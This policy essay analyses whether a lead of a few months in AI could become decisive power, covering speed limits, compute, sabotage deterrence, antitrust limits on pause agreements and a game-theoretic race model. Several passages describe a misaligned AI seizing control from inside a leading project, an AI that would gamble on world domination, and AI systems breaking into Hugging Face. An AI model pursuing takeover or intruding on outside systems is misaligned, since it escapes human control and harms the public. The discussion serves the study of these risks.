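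How much this correction matters for AI depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Today's frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, which favours the original argument, but followers also copy a lot. A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought that could be a better model, in which case the 30 ideas may be worth as much as before. He still believed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

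Christiano surprised Kokotajlo by agreeing that a major country could pull ahead in technology and eventually "win a war handily", but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could take control of it from within, using lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective.

### How much technology is a few months worth?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

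Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's. This agrees fairly well with Kokotajlo's estimate, since both think that 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress is enough to win easily. The value of a shorter lead depends on how much faster progress becomes:

| Military progress compared with its past speed | What a three-month lead is worth | What a one-month lead is worth |
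|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 30 times as fast | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 times as fast | 25 years | 8 years |

If a speed limit delays the leader by two months, a three-month lead shrinks to one. If military progress became ten times as fast, neither lead would come close to the coalition's advantage over Iraq. At a hundred times, a three-month lead would provide that advantage, but a one-month lead would not. The fear of small delays therefore depends on military progress becoming roughly a hundred times as fast, well beyond the tenfold speedup in Aschenbrenner's century in a decade.

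Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. But with a 126-day delay, a rival that was three months behind, obeyed no limit and didn't depend on copying the leader would reach superintelligence about a month before the leader.

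Aschenbrenner describes a case in which "mere months could be decisive". In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman systems. Those systems might be able to shut down an older military by hacking it, threaten every opposing leader with small drones, or develop new biological weapons. He calls this plausible but doesn't claim it is likely.

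### Does Amodei contradict himself?

Amodei made a similar argument, about countries rather than companies, before he proposed a speed limit. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI for a time. He wasn't sure that this would last, but he wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a footnote, he added that the goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

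The following month he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time on making its AI safe. If the United States and China were level, neither could spare the time. He called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". His solution was export controls, which lengthen the lead without requiring American companies to go faster.

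Amodei's 2026 essays follow the same plan. He now wants speed limits, but he also wants to hold "the line on export controls" and still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These positions are compatible because a country can build a lead and then give up part of it to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the same, and thought the United States might have to "cash in" some of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

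The difficulty is how short the lead is. Amodei's 2025 example used up a quarter of a two-year lead. A quarter of a three-month lead is about three weeks. That would cover the delay that Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause by the time AI research is fully automated, but not the delay from a wait of 60 to 90 days. The extra year or two he now hopes for is several times longer than the whole lead. His positions are therefore consistent only if China also slows down or the lead becomes much longer. And if self-improvement is what makes a lead durable, a country that restricts its own self-improvement while its rival does not gives up the process that was supposed to keep it ahead.

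### What could a leader do in three months?

Hacking would be the quickest way to use a lead, because it requires no new factories. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A country with the best such model could find flaws in a rival's power grid, communications or data centres and break in before the rival's own models found them.

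The damage might not last, because each attack helps the victim find the flaw it exploited, and the victim can use its own, slightly older AI to make repairs. The best closed models are already six or seven months ahead of open-weight ones in hacking, and no country has come to dominate the others as a result. That is some evidence that a short lead isn't decisive, but we can infer little from it about superhuman hackers, which could attack many more systems at once and might keep the victim from recovering.

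A leader could also improve the weapons it already has. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how AI becomes national power, he mentioned controlling drone swarms and analyzing intelligence. An army with 100,000 drones might install better control software within weeks, which is less time than it would need to design a new missile interceptor, test it and build thousands.

A company couldn't add chips quickly either. If its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by only about 26% in three months. Better methods could matter much more. Amodei wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that frontier companies often discover ways to get 1.2 times as much from their chips, sometimes twice as much, and once in a while ten times as much. A tenfold gain equals about two and a half years of growth in chips at that rate. Finding better methods is probably the best way for a leader to extend its lead within a few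 months, unless somebody steals them.

A government could also hold its rival back. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the US Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. A ban on sales acts slowly because the rival keeps the chips it has, but a government can cut off access to rented chips instantly, as Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk.

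If measures like these, or sabotage of training runs, halved the rival's speed, a lead equal to three months of the leader's progress would double to six months' worth in half a year. That is serious, but the leader would need to keep up the pressure for much longer than three months to make its lead permanent.

### Why power comes later than capability

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances would stop mattering. Amodei's own essay on DeepSeek partly supports this objection. He feared that even if the US and China had equally good AI, China could take a commanding lead because of its large industrial base and ability to direct more people and money to military uses.

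A follower with better factories might win despite being second in AI. Suppose the leader needs two years to turn a new capability into weapons in the field, and a follower three months behind needs only one year. The follower has its weapons after 15 months, nine months before the leader. If the United States were the leader in this case, it would gain more from building factories than from finishing its AI three months sooner.

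AI might shorten these delays. Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate factories, which would then build more robots and eventually produce billions of drones. But existing factories would have to build the first robots. He admits that many frictions could slow this down, and he predicts that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", which is far longer than the delays most speed limits would cause.

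A few hundred Spaniards with superior weapons conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, each with millions of people. But members of Grace's reading group pointed out that the Spaniards also had help from European diseases and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a closer parallel. The United States did not use it to take over the world. One member of the group thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the early American arsenal contained only a few bombs. Either way, this large lead did not become permanent, partly because production was slow and partly because the United States chose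 not to attack.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons, so even an overwhelming advantage in conventional weapons wouldn't let the United States safely impose its will on China, or China on the United States. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might disable the weapons, and cheap interceptors might shoot down whatever was left.

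Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They argued that an attacker can never be nearly certain a first strike will work, because it can't rehearse on the real target. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30, enough to destroy many cities. They consider cyberattack the most plausible danger, because a command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from bombs, but the networks that connect it to the weapons could still be hacked.

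Their argument is strong when the threat is a deliberate attack by a cautious government. It is weaker if the side in the lead can use threats instead of attacking, or if the decision is made by an AI that is less afraid of failure. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, pointed out that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but an AI with different goals might accept it.

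A rival might also act before the leader gains its advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. This could mean cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres (McKay, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

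Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, the belief that a small lead is decisive makes such a lead harder to use. The more China expects to lose everything in an American intelligence explosion, the more it would risk to prevent one, and the same holds for the United States if China leads. A speed limit that the rival can verify might then protect the leader by giving the rival less reason to attack.

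But a rival needs warning to sabotage a project. Spies might notice an 18-month takeoff, but a two-week one could be over before a government had agreed on what was happening. The rival would also have to do lasting damage to a project that may have copies of its models in many places, and accept the risk of retaliation. MAIM therefore gives more reason to doubt that a leader could win if takeoff lasts at least a year than if it lasts a few weeks.

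### Markets, wars and world domination

People who warn about "losing the race" may mean very different losses. A company can lose customers over a gap of a few weeks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the strength of a competitor's model accounts for 80 to 90% of how much it matters in the market. A company that accepts a speed limit alone therefore takes a commercial risk, even if progress doesn't compound. But customers can return just as quickly. Google looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Aschenbrenner notes that it was a serious competitor again a year and a half later.

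Military superiority requires a larger gap, because an army has to build weapons, learn to use them and supply them. The advantage also lasts longer, since the loser can't catch up just by releasing a better model. If the Gulf War is a good guide, a country needs a lead of a few decades of ordinary technological progress to win easily. A smaller lead may still bring useful advantages, such as better intelligence or stronger defences against hacking.

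A decisive strategic advantage is even harder to get. The leader has to overcome every rival, including nuclear powers and any coalition against it, and then stop them from recovering, which no country has done. A company would also need either its own government's support or the power to defy it. Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, a small group inside the Manhattan Project would have found it very hard to do the same.

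Evidence that AI companies overtake each other within weeks doesn't show that a few weeks could decide a war, though the political argument often moves from the first claim to the second. A Chinese model that outsells American ones would be bad for American companies, but it wouldn't mean that China could dictate terms to the United States.

Someone could gain great power quickly, with little lead over foreign rivals, by seizing control of their own country. In his June essay, Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power", for example by a leader whose automated army obeys orders that human soldiers would refuse. Moving faster than China does nothing to prevent this, because the danger comes from inside the country.

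### Winning by losing control

Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. If the United States lost control, the AI itself would have the decisive strategic advantage, and it would matter little which country had built it. Kokotajlo had this risk in mind in 2019, when he worried less about a group of people taking over the world than about a misaligned AI doing so from inside the leading project.

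A country that cares about the result should therefore try to be first and still in control, and the fastest pace may not give it the best chance of both. Suppose that the fastest pace gives it a 90% chance of being first but a 50% chance of losing control of what it builds, and that a slower pace lowers these chances to 60% and 20%. Its chance of being first and in control is then 45% at the fastest pace and 48% at the slower one.

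This reply depends on what the rival does. In the example, a slower pace raises the rival's chance of being first from 10% to 40%. The rival might also lose control, or keep control and use it badly. If alignment turns out to be easy, sprinting adds little danger and is the better choice. People who want to go fast are usually both more optimistic about alignment and more worried about China, and it is easy to mistake these two disagreements for one.

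Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing". Kokotajlo, who heads the same group, now argues for delay too. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, describes how the United States and China could avoid a race by being extremely open about their AI research. He wants an agreement because he believes that small leads can be decisive.

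### The assumptions behind the argument

A small delay can decide the outcome only if it changes who gets there first or leaves the leader too little time to act. A country a year ahead can lose three months and still arrive nine months early, while a country a week ahead has almost no lead to lose. The argument is strongest when the lead and the delay are about equal, as they would be if the American lead were three months and only American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days.

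For a small difference in speed to decide the outcome, AI has to improve so quickly that a few months of progress equal decades of technological progress at the ordinary rate. This could happen if p stays above 1 for long enough, or if growth is exponential but extremely fast. Weapons and other sources of power also have to improve at a similar speed, or hacking alone has to be enough. There is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but none so far that military technology is about to advance a hundred times as fast as it used to.

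For a small lead to decide the outcome, the rival must also fail to copy the leader's advances, and fail to deter or sabotage the leader in time. The leader must keep control of its AI and be willing to use its power to stop everyone else. If the leader isn't willing, its rivals will get the same technology a few months later. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it wasn't willing to use that power to stop other countries from building them.

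The risk is worth worrying about even if no step towards it is certain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress compounds fast enough, a 30% chance that the leader could then turn its lead into power in time, and a 30% chance that the result would then be permanent. The chance of all three is 2.7%, which is very high for something as bad as permanent domination by a hostile state. If a speed limit were certain to give such a state the lead, someone who thought losing control of AI would be equally bad should accept the limit only if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than 2.7 percentage points.

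## How does the cost depend on who has to obey the limit?

A speed limit costs a developer its lead only if the follower slows down less than the developer does. The AI Futures Project's estimates cover the developer that obeys. What happens to its lead also depends on the follower:

remaining lead = old lead − leader's delay + follower's delay

The follower may slow down because a law or treaty binds it too, because it has worse models to copy from the leader, or because a government cuts off its chip supply at the same time.

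### When is the lead used up?

Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The table applies these estimates to leads of three and seven months, which are roughly the measured gaps between open-weight and closed models in general ability and in hacking, respectively.

| Leader's delay | Share of it that also hits the follower | A 3-month lead becomes | A 7-month lead becomes |
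|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 1 month | 5 months |
| 2 months | half | 2 months | 6 months |
| 3.5 to 5 months | none | 0.5 to 2 months behind | 2 to 3.5 months |
| 3.5 to 5 months | half | 0.5 to 1.25 months | 4.5 to 5.25 months |

If the follower doesn't slow down at all, a three-month lead runs out between the two milestones, even though the rule stays the same. A seven-month lead lasts past both milestones.

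The "old lead" is the lead the developer would have had at the same milestone without the limit. A follower with fewer chips might be three months behind today but five months behind at the later milestone, which would give the developer more room to slow down. A follower that makes all its progress by copying can catch up with the developer but not overtake it.

### One company slows down alone

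A limit that binds only one American company hurts that company much more than the country, because its nearest unrestricted rival is another American company, only weeks behind. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of the best Chinese company. If Anthropic alone accepts a two-month delay, it ends up a month behind OpenAI, but the American lead over China shrinks only from three months to two. Because OpenAI would hold that lead, it would shrink no further even if Anthropic stopped for good. The limit would delay the most advanced AI by at most one month, unless Anthropic's example persuaded others to slow down too.

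In autumn 2026, people who fear AI argued about whether a company should do this anyway. Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*, which attacked a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if the race continues without them, that their worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others don't.

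Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback, Plan C, is for safety-minded companies to save their lead for a joint pause just before superintelligence, when they would work on alignment. A company that stops today will have no lead left to use then. The economics writer Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that precautions are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused now, he expects that the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

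How much safety work Plan C allows depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use. If every leading American company joined the pause, they could use their lead over China instead, but if even one refused, the available time would fall back to weeks.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that anyone can reason this way. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier essays between logical argument, which works better for people who are right, and violence, which works equally well for everyone. He argues that Plan C is like violence in this respect. Each company and country thinks it is the responsible one, so each concludes that it should go faster. If they all do, their leads stay about the same and dangerous AI arrives sooner.

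Alexander replied that he too prefers bargaining. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would come from something like Plan C. But he thinks reasonable forms of unilateral stopping would probably help both plans, for instance when resignations from a laboratory alarm the public. Häggström thinks someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt a 60–90 day wait unless OpenAI and the others do too.

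Irving's conditional pause avoids part of this dispute, because the company resumes if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can also move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. Irving describes a narrow version that stops only large training runs and a broad one that also stops small experiments aimed at capabilities.

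If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six-week postponement sets it back by two or three days, a failed attempt at the narrow version would delay the company very little. A month of the broad version would set it back by about a month, which may be its whole lead over its nearest rival. Unfortunately, the narrow version is also less convincing, because a competitor that knows the pause delays the company by two days has little reason to take it as proof that the company is serious.

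### Only the leader abstains

In June, the programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule that would bind only the leading laboratory, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", Howard wrote, and no laboratory could pull far ahead of the rest. He wants to open self-improvement up to as many people as possible, not slow it down, and he offered the rule as a test of whether a leader that calls for a slowdown means it.

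Howard's definition doesn't guarantee what he says it does. If the second-ranked laboratory may do research with the best model in the world, it can build a better one and take the lead. The new leader then has to abstain, but the old leader may use the new leader's model, and the two can go on overtaking each other. Progress would slow somewhat, since the laboratory that knows the best model best could never use it for research, but recursive self-improvement would continue.

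The rule shrinks the leader's lead more than any other kind of limit, because it delays the leader and also gives the follower a better research tool. The follower's delay in the formula therefore becomes negative. If the leader loses two months and the follower gains one from using the leader's model, a three-month lead disappears.

Howard's argument about the balance of power is stronger. Under his rule, a laboratory couldn't use a secret advantage to get far ahead of everyone else, which is how most scenarios of decisive advantage begin. But a laboratory could escape the rule by keeping its best model private, so that nobody could rank it. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works a little like Howard's rule if the company sells the new model during the wait.

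### Why a small lead makes competitors take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of Decker's fear that a shrinking lead causes recklessness. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

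A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That is also its chance of success, so the gamble is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The gamble pays if

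s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ/e, the level at which the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. A lead is "small" in this model if Δ is less than e. With enmity at e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, those risks drop to zero and 60%.

The paper has no regulator, but it's easy to add one. Since precautions are what slows a team down, a legal minimum of safety acts as a speed limit. The table shows what a minimum of 0.5 does when Δ = 0.2 and e = 1:

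| Who has to obey the minimum | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Only the leader | Runner-up | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

If only the leader has to obey the limit, the runner-up wins with a safety level just below 0.3. If both have to obey it, the runner-up can't go below 0.5, so the leader can use its whole lead for precautions, raising its own safety level to almost 0.7, and still finish first.

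The risk in the middle row is slightly lower than with no rule, but the leader loses the race to a team whose victory it considers as bad as a disaster. A weaker minimum of 0.3 for the leader alone would be worse for everyone, because the runner-up would win with a safety level of about 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. By this logic, the monthly capability reports in California's SB 27 could encourage risk-taking if they came without a binding limit.

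The percentages apply only within the model, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. Precautions don't always slow a company down, as OpenAI's forced pauses show. Every team in the model knows the true risk, but a team that expects alignment to be easy will cut more precautions than one that does. The model also counts only the winner's mistakes, but unreleased systems can do harm too, and one of the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face was a research system that hadn't been released. Finally, the model gives the winner the whole prize. A company that lost only a month's sales by finishing a month late would have much less reason to gamble.

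The teams also choose their safety levels once and cannot make promises to each other. Real companies watch each other for years, and good practices sometimes spread. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

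Recent behaviour is a weak test of the model. The top American companies are so close together that in the model they would take almost no precautions, yet Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI paused work on its best models. The companies may be less hostile to each other than in the model's worst case, or, as Lifland's estimate suggests, some of these delays may have set the companies back too little to affect the race. The difference between the last two rows of the table doesn't depend on any particular numbers, because a close rival has a reason to undercut a limit it can ignore.

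### One country slows down together

Amodei's September plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then moves to limits agreed among democracies and finally to worldwide limits, though he doesn't insist on this order. Anthropic has already committed to the first stage on its own. The evaluators, such as METR's staff, get roughly the same access as employees. They report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models, much like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This adds almost no delay, and it lets competitors believe a company's promise to slow down.

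If only the leading American company had to obey the limit, a two-month delay would lose it the lead, because its nearest rival is only weeks behind. When every American company has to obey, the same delay leaves their order unchanged. The nearest rival not bound by the limit is then Chinese and months behind, so the United States loses at most two months of its three-month lead.

According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the companies don't simply agree to a limit because they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for restraint.

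If companies mainly want market share, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by racing, even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so evaluators won't be enough and only penalties can hold an agreement together. But a company that fears losing control of its AI would rather slow down with its rival than win alone. It needs only proof that the rival is slowing down too, which evaluators could supply.

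An agreement between the companies may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are the standard example, and that a joint promise to stop developing products looks a lot like one. A company that pauses by itself avoids this legal risk because it has made no agreement.

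Felstead compares versions of a scheme in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact but still resembles one, since one company's failed test stops another company's work. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence, because when engineers argued in an earlier case that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

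On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order. No court has ruled on the merits, but companies' lawyers will consider the damages they could owe if they lost.

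U.S. officials have shown little sympathy for AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competition. The lawyer Evan Miller is more hopeful, and thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers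 suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

A law would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. That favours a bill like SB 27 over a private pact. A law would also reduce some of the suspicion about motives, since legislators would set the limit instead of the companies that profit from it.

A national limit still can't last longer than the national lead plus whatever delay reaches China. The next table shows how much of an American delay China would have to share for the two countries to end up level:

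| American delay | With a 3-month lead | With a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | none |
| 1 year | 75% | 42% |
| 2 years | 88% | 71% |
| 5 years | 95% | 88% |

The AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Amodei is about whether a domestic slowdown is enough. Lifland reads him as believing that it could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, even with AI doing some of the safety research, and that a national limit can't provide that much time by itself.

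A delay of about a year is more feasible. In the earlier example of a follower that depends on copying, the leader could slow from 1.9 units a month to 1 before losing its lead. A year's work would then take it almost 23 months. This would provide nearly all of Amodei's extra year without a treaty, but it would use up the whole lead and would work only if the follower depends that much on copying. Bauschard doubts that a small lead in AI matters much, but still thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

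### All countries obey the same limit

The Toda Peace Institute objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, rules can't apply only to a coalition of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next big advance. IFP would start smaller, with the existing dialogue between the United States and China. Officials there could draft guidelines for rapid progress in AI and prepare ways to check compliance.

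If everyone slows down by the same percentage, the leader takes longer to reach any given level of capability but keeps its advantage. Suppose a follower is three months behind and everyone drops to two thirds of their former speed. The follower now needs 4.5 months to reach the leader's present level, but the leader also advances more slowly during that time, so the ratio between their capabilities doesn't change.

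Rules that sound equally fair can treat the leader quite differently:

| Rule for everyone | Effect on a leader with more chips |
|---|---|
| The same percentage of compute for research | It keeps its advantage in research compute |
| The same number of chips for research | It loses that advantage |
| The same minimum waiting period | It may slow down first, if its rounds are shorter |
| No passing a capability threshold until safeguards are ready | It stops first, and followers catch up while it waits |

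If a leader is three months ahead and stops at a threshold for three months to work on its safeguards, its followers will catch up. They may also copy its method once it has one that works. China therefore has reason to prefer thresholds or an equal number of chips, while the United States has reason to prefer percentage limits. The same conflict exists between companies. Karpf noted that Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters in a row when Amodei proposed his slowdown. A percentage limit would have suited Anthropic better than a threshold.

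A speed limit on AI also doesn't slow everything else. Construction of chip factories and power stations continues at its usual pace, as does spying, so more of each gets done for every step of AI progress. This helps whoever is behind in AI but catching up in those areas.

### What cheating does to the lead

A country that secretly ignores the limit gains on those that obey it, just as a rival exempt from the limit would. If the cheater starts three months behind and runs at full speed while everyone else runs at two-thirds speed, it gains a month of progress every three months and catches up in nine. If everyone else runs at half speed, it catches up in six months, and if they run at a tenth of full speed, in a little over three. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner when the limit is stricter.

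They don't have to be perfect. If they discover the cheating after three months in the two-thirds example, the leader has lost one month of its lead and can speed up again. A government that expects to be caught that early has little to gain by cheating.

Felstead points out that every participant, including the leader, has a large incentive to defect, and a leader that did so would pull away from followers that complied. China and the United States would therefore each want inspectors in the other's data centres.

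A cheater's gain also depends on what it has to hide. Under a 15% cap on research compute, a laboratory that secretly used 20% would go about 15% faster by the square-root rule. If its rival had 3.5 times as many chips and obeyed the cap, the cheater would need to use more than half of its own chips for research to match the rival's speed, which would be hard to hide. Breaking a waiting period would be easier to hide, because the laboratory would only have to load a newer model onto chips that already do research. An inspector who counted chips or measured electricity would see no difference.
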